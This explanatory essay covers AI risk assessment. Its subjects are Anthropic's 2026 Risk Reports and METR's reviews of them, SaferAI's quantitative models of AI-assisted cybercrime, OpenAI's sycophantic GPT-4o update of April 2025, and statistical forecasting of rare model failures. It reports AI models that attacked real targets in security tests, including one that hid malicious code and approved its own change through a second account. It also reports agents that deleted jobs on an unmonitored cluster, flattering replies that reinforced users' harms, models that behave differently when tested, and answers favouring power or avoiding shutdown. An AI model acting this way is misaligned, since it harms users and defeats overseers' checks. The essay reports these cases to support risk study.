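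The outcome Anthropic fears most, as quoted by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is that effective scale grows between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. Anthropic regards a doubled rate, which means 81-fold growth in a year, as a possible early warning of this. By the same formula, a thousandfold year is only 3.1 times the normal speed, so the warning would come closer to the danger than the gap between 81 and 1,000 suggests.

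### Two reports compared

Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* (2026) in February, with version 3.0 of the policy. The second *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. Anthropic relied on this 186-page report when it announced that its best models did not require a pause.

| Threat | February rating | August rating | Main new evidence or change |
|---|---|---|---|
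| Misalignment | Very low | Low | Models attacked real targets during cybersecurity tests |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence | Key evaluations had saturated and AI was speeding up research |
| Non-novel weapons | Very low, later corrected to low | Low | Classifiers had been off for some users for 11 months |
| Novel weapons | Low | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Models may give significant uplift; Anthropic rewrote the threshold |

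Sources differ on the February rating for automated research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, describes the rating as unchanged at low. METR, which had examined that section closely, gives the February rating as very low in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

The higher misalignment rating followed several incidents, including one in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In late July, the Institute ran one challenge 122 times with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, after removing their normal safeguards and giving them internet access. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets. Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable released model, took 17 of them. In the most serious case, a model tried to hide malicious code in an open-source project and used a second account to approve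 its own change.

Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of very low, but it chose low because of the added uncertainty. That was a move in the right direction, because one of the eight claims in its case is that its list of threats is sufficient. Surprising behaviour is a reason to doubt that claim, even if the behaviour matches none of the listed threats.

The change is hard to interpret because the ratings have no clear definitions. In its safety report on Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) described alignment risk as low in the summary and very low in the body, then corrected the summary to very low on 25 June. Seven weeks later, it rated the risk low in its Risk Report. Mowshowitz would lean towards medium. Nobody can show that any of these ratings is wrong without knowing what probability or amount of harm separates them.

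Anthropic's clearest evaluations of automated research had saturated. It also used CoBench, a set of past internal research problems, to test how often a model could find a problem's underlying cause. Anthropic estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic had left out the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, so these scores understate the share of all such problems that the models could solve.

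By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. The company said its research was significantly faster as a result, but not yet twice as fast.

The unchanged rating for novel weapons is the least informative, because Anthropic changed the threshold in May from models that could "significantly help" the relevant groups to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may provide significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. It would have been much harder to say that they did not meet the old one.

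The August report also gives rough probabilities for novel weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts the chance that a given group attempts to make one at 1% to 10%, and the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%. It puts the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the three gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each group. For ten such groups, the range would be roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the extremes that Mowshowitz quotes from the report. He considers the 5% to 20% estimate far too low, especially for accidents. Even if Anthropic's ranges are right, the label "low" covers estimates that differ by a factor of 400.

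### Eleven months without classifiers

The most serious mistake in the February report concerned the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admits that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

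The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the classifiers and the logging of anything they would have flagged, so there was no record to alert anyone. Anthropic had not considered these platforms a source of risk when it wrote the February report.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used a Claude model to search the stored conversations. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from contractors hired to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen contractor tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also argues that most conversations were too short to give much help with a weapon.

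These findings are reassuring, though the search could have missed misuse that the model did not detect. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely, and it changed its February rating from very low to low six months later.

The model's ability was the same before and after this correction, so no capability test could have revealed the error. The new reporting cycle did help, because Anthropic has to report departures from the safeguards it described earlier. But the rules for updates between reports apply only to new models, so they don't require an update when Anthropic discovers that a safeguard has failed. Anthropic described the gap in its August report, after the gap had ended in April.

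### METR's reviews

METR, the group behind the time-horizon chart, has reviewed several of these assessments. It judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The evidence included saturated evaluations and a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) recommended surveying more people, framing the questions differently and offering more detailed answer options. It also wanted Anthropic to report evidence that could give earlier warning.

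METR would probably have disagreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low if it had considered only the original evidence. It accepted that conclusion in May because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had. The rating may therefore have been correct, but Anthropic had not shown this when it published the rating.

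Anthropic has revised an assessment during METR's reviews before. METR (2026) examined a February report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It received a revised version in March and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match. On automated research, Anthropic moved towards METR's view in its August report, raising its rating and expressing less confidence.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR disagrees with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which it thinks these models had plausibly already crossed.

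A wider study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out the same day. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR did not measure effective scale, but in the policy's example that range would correspond to between 17-fold and 729-fold growth a year. The low end is well short of the threshold, while the high end is close to the thousandfold growth that Anthropic fears.

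Outsiders cannot narrow this range by checking the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic did so to avoid helping competitors speed up their work, which is a sensible reason. METR still published its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

The policy requires a full external review if Anthropic both concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and significantly redacts the report. The reviewer can then publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review, which may be public or private. In August, Anthropic did not conclude that a model had crossed the threshold, and the Trust had not requested a review, so the policy did not require one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment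 in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under weaker terms. These METR researchers worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the researchers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has since agreed to give outside assessors more access.

According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

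### The dispute over the dropped pause

Critics' main objection is that Anthropic removed its promise to stop before keeping it could require much sacrifice. Anthropic still thinks a pause might be necessary. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that in June Anthropic called for the world to keep open the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But the company will not commit to pausing while competitors continue.

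The changes to the thresholds add to this complaint. Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel weapons in May and the one for automated research in July, a week before the end of the period covered by the August report. It gave reasons for both changes, and the definition of a doubled rate did need work. Mowshowitz accepts that a company should sometimes relax a rule when it has good evidence. But he argues that this should require much stronger justification when a model is about to cross the threshold, and that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case should not count.

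Before publishing its August report, Anthropic also used Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the misalignment section with internal documents and messages. The model's review described the section as candid and largely faithful, but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized the complete redaction of an important incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not fully address them in the report. This review cannot replace an independent one, because the model was reviewing a risk assessment of itself.

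There is also evidence that Anthropic can miss its own failures. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest of Anthropic's test incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began looking through its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

In Anthropic's defence, the reports disclose much that it could have kept private. Besides the classifier gap, it disclosed that training had accidentally exposed some models' private reasoning to grading, which may teach a model to disguise its reasoning. The error affected 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reported that an employee's AI agents ran without monitoring on a sensitive computing cluster, and that staff found out only after one agent had deleted many jobs. Mowshowitz at first doubted the value of the reports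 but now welcomes them. If each such disclosure could trigger a pause, Anthropic would have a strong reason to disclose less.

Anthropic has also held back a model when its policy did not require it to. It kept Mythos 5 from general release because of the model's hacking ability, even though cyberattacks are not among the four threats, and instead released a version with stronger safeguards.

The argument that candour is better than a promise nobody would keep holds only if Anthropic would have broken its old promise. It might have, but nobody knows, because the company met ASL-3 at a reasonable cost and replaced the levels before it reached ASL-4. Anthropic could also be candid and still make commitments, by publishing the same reports and stating in advance what it would do if a rating rose to medium or high. The policy does not tie any rating to a particular safeguard or delay, so Anthropic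 could have carried on as before even if it had agreed with Mowshowitz that the misalignment risk was medium.

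## Estimating the probability of harm: models of AI-assisted cybercrime

A label such as "low" can cover estimates that differ by a factor of 400, as Anthropic's did for novel weapons. SaferAI, which graded company frameworks against practice in other industries, has made the fullest attempt so far to replace such labels with probabilities and sums of money. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) describes its method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, applies the method to cybercrime.

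### From an attack scenario to a yearly loss

The first of the method's six steps is to choose scenarios. Nobody can model every possible attack, so the team combined types of attacker, target and method, and kept nine combinations. It favoured attacks that were already common and dropped any in which it expected AI to make no real difference. It measured harm only in dollars.

Next, the team split each scenario into four factors:

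expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

It then used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 goals that attackers pursue during a break-in, to divide the chance of success into stages, all of which must succeed for the attack to work.

The third step is to estimate a baseline, the loss expected if AI gives attackers no useful help. The team took figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the specialist press, and an outside expert checked each scenario. These data have large gaps because attackers seldom reveal their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

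In the fourth step, the team looked for tests that could indicate how much an AI model would help. It considered about two dozen and used Cybench, which consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which is built from 40 real software flaws. Neither measures how well a model deceives people, although several of the scenarios depend on deception.

No data connect a score on these tests to success in a real attack, so the fifth step relies on expert judgement. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. It asked them, for example, how likely attackers would be to get through a given stage if they had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Each specialist had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values,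 and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

This took so much time that the nine experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other scenarios, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts, and one human specialist looked for implausible results.

The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. After many repetitions, the results show how likely different losses are.

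### A four-stage example

Suppose that an attack has four stages, and that AI helps only with the third.

| Stage | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Plausible range with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Whole attack | 3% | 6% | 1.9% to 14.4% |

Without AI, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%. Doubling the probability of the third stage from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the total to 6%.

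Multiplying the probabilities for each stage is correct only if each one is the chance of passing that stage for attackers who have passed all the earlier ones. For example, in a two-stage attack on two equally common kinds of company, attackers might pass each stage 80% of the time against weak companies and 20% of the time against strong ones. Multiplying the 50% averages for the two stages gives a success rate of 25%, but the true rate is 34%, because most attackers who pass the first stage are facing a weak company. Murray and colleagues therefore asked their experts for conditional probabilities.

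The last row of the table gives the extremes, with all four stages at the bottom or the top of their ranges. If the errors at different stages are unrelated, they will partly cancel out. Assuming every value within a range is equally likely, 90% of simulated results would then fall between about 3.5% and 9%. But an expert who overrates attackers at one stage may well overrate them at all four. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the 90% range widens to about 2% to 13%.

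The other factors add more uncertainty. With 1,000 attempts a year and a loss of $200,000 per success, AI raises the expected loss from $6 million to $12 million. If the number of attempts and the loss per success could each be half or double those figures, the 90% range for the loss with AI is about $4 million to $34 million, even if the errors are unrelated.

### Results for nine kinds of attack

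Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI. One was the best available in October 2025, when leading models solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The other was a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected loss with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Diverting business payments | Higher (largest relative increase) |
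| One to three people | Stealing data for extortion | Higher |
| One to three people | Stealing and selling login details | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Overloading online services | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| Highly capable institution | Disrupting small infrastructure | Higher |
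| Highly capable institution | Disrupting large infrastructure | Higher |
| Leading state agency | Espionage | Lower |

The team had selected scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so the seven increases do not mean that AI helps with seven-ninths of cybercrime. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others mainly from AI raising their chance of success or the damage they did.

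The two decreases are doubtful. The simulated experts argued that AI would mislead or slow down already skilled attackers, which is possible, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. If the baseline for an attack has a best guess of $1 million and a small chance of a $50 million loss, the average is well above $1 million. An estimator who keeps the best guess but leaves out the $50 million case lowers the average without having any reason to think that AI makes the attack less harmful.

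In the ransomware scenario for small companies, the probabilities given by the nine people and the simulated experts differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts' figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the people's. Because these differences multiply, the people's estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be much too low.

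The experts also disagreed with each other, and more so about the effects of stronger AI. Their average estimate of the loss was above the middle half of the simulated results, so a minority of very bad outcomes accounted for much of the expected loss. Some of their answers were odd. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same figure for every level of AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

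### Updating the estimate for a new AI model

The link between test scores and risk makes the method quick to update. When a new AI model appears, testers run it on the two benchmarks, find the hardest task it can solve, look up the experts' estimates for that level and repeat the simulation. They do not need to consult the experts again. The lookup is approximate, because a model may solve a hard task and fail an easier one.

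Assessors can also combine the experts' views with new test results. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), another paper from the project, recommends doing this with Bayesian statistics, which treats an expert's estimate as a belief to revise as evidence arrives. In the four-stage example, suppose the experts hold their estimate of 0.6 for the third stage as firmly as if they had seen six successes in ten trials. The new model then succeeds in 18 of 20 trials on a copy of a real system. The revised estimate is (6 + 18) / (10 + 20) = 0.8, and the estimated chance of a successful attack rises from 6% to 8%. If the copy is easier to attack than the real system, the revised estimate may be too high, and more trials on the copy will make the assessors more confident without correcting the error.

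A quick update stops working when the benchmark saturates. Suppose 0.6 is the figure for the hardest task in the test. A later model that could pass the third stage 90% of the time would still receive 0.6, so the estimate would stay at 6% even though the true figure was 9%. Public hacking tests can saturate within months, as one did with Astra. A harder test needs new expert estimates, which take weeks or months to collect.

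Models have more room to improve on practice networks, where they have to carry out a long attack. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps in a simulated attack as the best model 18 months earlier, and that a full attempt cost about £65. Testing a new model is therefore cheap compared with paying experts to interpret the result.

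Other inputs to a risk model go out of date, as test scores do. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop on risk modelling with 22 experts, suggest listing the assumptions behind each estimate, with the evidence for them. Modellers would then update the estimate when an assumption fails, or when a new kind of attack or a much more capable AI model appears. Participants generally preferred such triggers to a fixed calendar alone, but some doubted that the field had enough money and staff to keep up.

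### What could make the estimates wrong

The hardest problem is checking the estimates against events. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that most worry AI developers have not happened. *Threat Modeling*, a page by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes a catastrophic attack on the US power grid as one that leaves around 100 million people without power for a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far.

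Ordinary cybercrime leaves more evidence, but even its present cost is uncertain. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates this cost to provide a baseline for judging the size of any increase from AI. The estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024.

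Murray and colleagues argue that numerical estimates at least make mistakes visible. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage that doesn't happen, someone can find out why. This is true of a tenfold rise, but a 20% rise would be hard to distinguish from changes in reporting. It would be even harder to attribute to AI, because as criminals adopt AI, there will be fewer attacks without it for comparison.

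Uplift trials can check part of a model by measuring how many novices with an AI system complete one stage of an attack. A result close to the experts' estimate would support that figure but provide little evidence about the number of attackers or the damage they do.

Asking more experts does not help if they all make the same mistake. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent and widely reported failure. If all nine do so, their answers will be close together and the final range will be misleadingly narrow. The five simulated experts are more prone to this problem because they are all the same AI model with different instructions.

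The models also assume that defences stay the same and that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI. In the four-stage example, suppose that an attempt costs the attacker $5,000 and a success brings in $100,000. At a 3% chance of success, an attempt brings in $3,000 on average, so most criminals would lose money. At 6%, it brings in $6,000, and the attack becomes profitable. The number of attempts might then grow from 1,000 to 5,000, making the victims' expected loss $60 million instead of $12 million. Defenders would respond too, and if they halved the attackers' chance of passing the first stage, overall success would fall back to 3%. *A Mythos moment* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that AI strengthens both sides but that the costs may favour attackers.

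Jackson and colleagues add that many current models probably give a lower bound on total risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. SaferAI's nine scenarios also leave out kinds of attack that nobody has thought of yet.

### Asking for the final answer directly

Asking experts to estimate the total harm directly would avoid some of these problems, since they could allow for changing defences and unfamiliar attacks. Some surveys already ask for such estimates. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. In a survey reported by the University of Queensland (2026), experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of risk were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody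 acted to reduce risk over the next five years, but only five kinds were if people took practical precautions.

An expert's direct estimate of the probability of harm may well be more accurate than a risk model's when the model leaves out something important. But it is less useful for deciding what to do, because it does not show which stage of an attack to defend or which assumption to test. Two experts who both answer "10%" may also be thinking of different events.

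GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* combines the two approaches in a smaller model of malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data. It divides the risk into what attackers can do, whether they want to do it and how much damage would follow, and adds a small survey of security experts and forecasters. It estimates that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the most powerful methods of spreading, the extra damage could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year. The estimate is very uncertain, but it depends on only a few assumptions, which readers can examine.

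### The case for writing the numbers down

Supporters of numerical models reasonably answer the charge of false precision by pointing out that companies already act on estimates they do not state. A company that releases a model because its safeguards are "sufficient" has decided that the remaining risk is small enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* likewise argues that when companies set no explicit limit, their choice of safeguards defines the risk they accept, and outsiders have difficulty challenging it.

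Writing down an estimate for each stage of an attack helps reviewers find the source of a disagreement. If one reviewer puts the chance of a successful attack at 3% and another at 6%, they can compare their figures for each stage. If they differ only on the third stage, they can commission a test of it.

The history of nuclear safety partly supports this view. Critics attacked the probability estimates in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and the US regulator withdrew part of its endorsement in January 1979. The study was still useful because it had drawn attention to small faults and human error as causes of serious accidents, and both contributed to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979.

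For the same reason, SaferAI's models are better for comparing precautions than for predicting losses. In the four-stage example, a precaution that halves the chance of passing a stage halves the expected loss, whether criminals make 1,000 attempts or 10,000. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions. If the same precaution ranks first in all of them, a defender can have some confidence in it even when the estimates of total damage differ. That confidence would be misplaced if all the models were built on the assumption that attackers never adapt.

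### Numerical limits on risk

Setting a limit on risk requires more accurate estimates than comparing risks does. Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where US rules require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. Engineers can test aircraft parts for long periods and collect records from thousands of identical machines, and the parts do not adapt to get around precautions.

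*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends using expert judgement to estimate AI risk by noting that nuclear regulators, who work with less data, also use it. But nuclear experts assess plants with known designs, whereas SaferAI asked its experts about AI models that did not yet exist.

Anterola and colleagues propose limits on the expected harm that AI adds, with the harm adjusted for how a company releases a model. Suppose a model would add $2 billion a year in harm from cybercrime if anyone could use it through the company's servers. If restricting it to approved customers cuts exposure to a fifth, the added harm falls to $400 million. If publishing the weights triples exposure, the added harm rises to $6 billion. Under a limit of $1 billion a year, the company could offer the model only to approved customers.

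This ties the decision to the conditions of release, which a capability threshold leaves out. But the outcome in the example depends entirely on the multipliers of one-fifth and three, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is weakest here. They chose their own values for illustration. They found too little evidence to propose any numerical limit for biological risks.

A limit also has to specify how sure an assessor must be. Murray and colleagues give the example of being 90% confident that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. A rule that required this much confidence before anyone acted would allow a great deal of risk. Suppose a regulator sets a 5% limit on the chance that the four-stage attack succeeds. If the estimation errors are unrelated, there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true figure is above the limit. The release would then go ahead if the regulator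 had to be 90% sure that the figure was above the limit, but not if the developer had to be 90% sure that it was below. Jackson and colleagues favour cautious, high-end estimates for setting limits, but a model that covers only some kinds of attack cannot supply them, however carefully the range is calculated.

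## A harm missed before release: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Risk models leave out the kinds of harm that nobody has thought of, but OpenAI's staff had already discussed this one, and the company still missed it before release. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

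Besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

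### Changes that looked good one at a time

To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Staff often test many small changes separately before combining them in one model.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

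In an invented example of how this can happen, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. One proposed change adds user ratings with a weight of 0.3, and another halves the weight of the main signal.

| Training | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| User ratings added | 0.95 | 0.87 |
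| Main signal halved | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Both changes | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The honest answer is preferred when either change is made alone, but not when both are made together. Ten changes can be combined in more than 1,000 ways, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A developer therefore has to rely on tests of the finished model.

### Good numbers and an uneasy feeling

OpenAI tested the finished model with "offline" evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it.

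None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

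The A/B test was also not fully independent of the update's training. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had used the same kind of feedback as a reward when training the update. A model trained this way will tend to get better ratings even if its answers have not improved.

The only warning came from experienced staff, who spend time talking to each new model before launch. Some of them said that this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had told them to look for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

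The choice is easier to criticise in hindsight, because a vague unease among a few testers is weak evidence. But OpenAI could have delayed the personality change for a week, with little harm to itself, while someone found out what the testers had noticed. Releasing it without that check risked more harm than waiting.

### Four days in use

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

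OpenAI could act this quickly because the problem was common and easy to see. It also ran the model on its own servers, so it could replace the model for everyone. A harm that affected one conversation in 100,000, or that users preferred not to mention, would have taken longer to find.

The amount of harm is unknown. OpenAI acknowledged possible dangers to mental health, but neither of its accounts estimates how many people were harmed. A *New York Times* article about people whose mental health had deteriorated after conversations with a chatbot prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode. People had described chatbots reinforcing delusions before the update too, so such a case is evidence about the update only if the conversations took place during the few days it was in use.

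OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, invite some users to try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

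Blocking releases on qualitative evidence is the most important of these promises and the hardest to keep. If testers feel uneasy about most updates, managers will learn to ignore their warnings. OpenAI has not said how often such warnings turn out to be right. Recording this would help it decide how much weight to give future warnings.

Testing for sycophancy has since become common. In its pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, for example, Anthropic reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic than the previous version but slightly more likely to discourage or lecture users.

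### Why a test can miss a harm

The harm from the GPT-4o update was missed mainly because nobody had tested for it. Tests can also miss a harm because it is too rare to appear in them, because it arises only over long use or in combination with tools, or because the model behaves differently when tested. These problems need different remedies. Writing a new test helps with a neglected harm, but running that test many times won't reveal the harm if the model recognises the test and behaves differently.

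Prolonged use probably played some part in the GPT-4o case as well. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up applies to a single reply, and someone who is told every evening that their plans are brilliant might approve of each reply and still be worse off after a month.

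### The arithmetic of rare harms

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no harmful replies. The true rate may still be above zero. If p is the chance of a harmful reply, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 tests, the upper limit is about 3 in 10,000. If people have 10 million conversations with the model every day, as many as 3,000 of them could be harmful even if none of the 10,000 tests found harm.

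| True rate | Harmful conversations per day | Chance that 10,000 tests find none |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 99% |

To be 95% confident that the rate is below one harmful conversation a day, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure. This figure assumes that the tests resemble real conversations and that the developer notices every harmful reply. If a grading program catches only half of the harmful replies, the upper limit on the rate doubles from 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000.

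Developers partly overcome this by choosing prompts that are likely to cause failures. This makes failures easier to find, but developers can no longer tell from the results how often they will happen in ordinary use.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Recording a harmless reply as a pass leaves out how likely the model was to give a harmful one. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might refuse it every time or comply once in 1,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to predict failures that have not yet appeared. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour.

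Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. As more people use a model, someone will eventually send a worse query than any in the test set. Extreme value theory describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the sample's size. Engineers use this branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They then assume that among the highest scores

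log(1/n) = aψ + b

where ψ is the score that only one query in n exceeds. They find a and b by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set, and extend the line to larger values of n.

So each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log(1/p) for the worst query by the same fraction. Suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 queries succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. In base 10, log(1/p) falls from 4 to 3, so the fraction is three-quarters.

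| Number of queries | log(1/p) for the worst query | Its chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |

Small probabilities also add up over many queries, even when no single query looks alarming. If 100,000 different queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

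To test the method, the researchers used a model to write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst results among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the worst query across a wider range of settings, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

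Those forecasts were useful but rough. In the wider test, they were off by a factor of about 50 on average. Still, the method underestimated the danger only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter most here because they might persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

The researchers also tested whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose answers that gained it power or kept it from being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer under any prompt were off by five percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the test set had made such an answer more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

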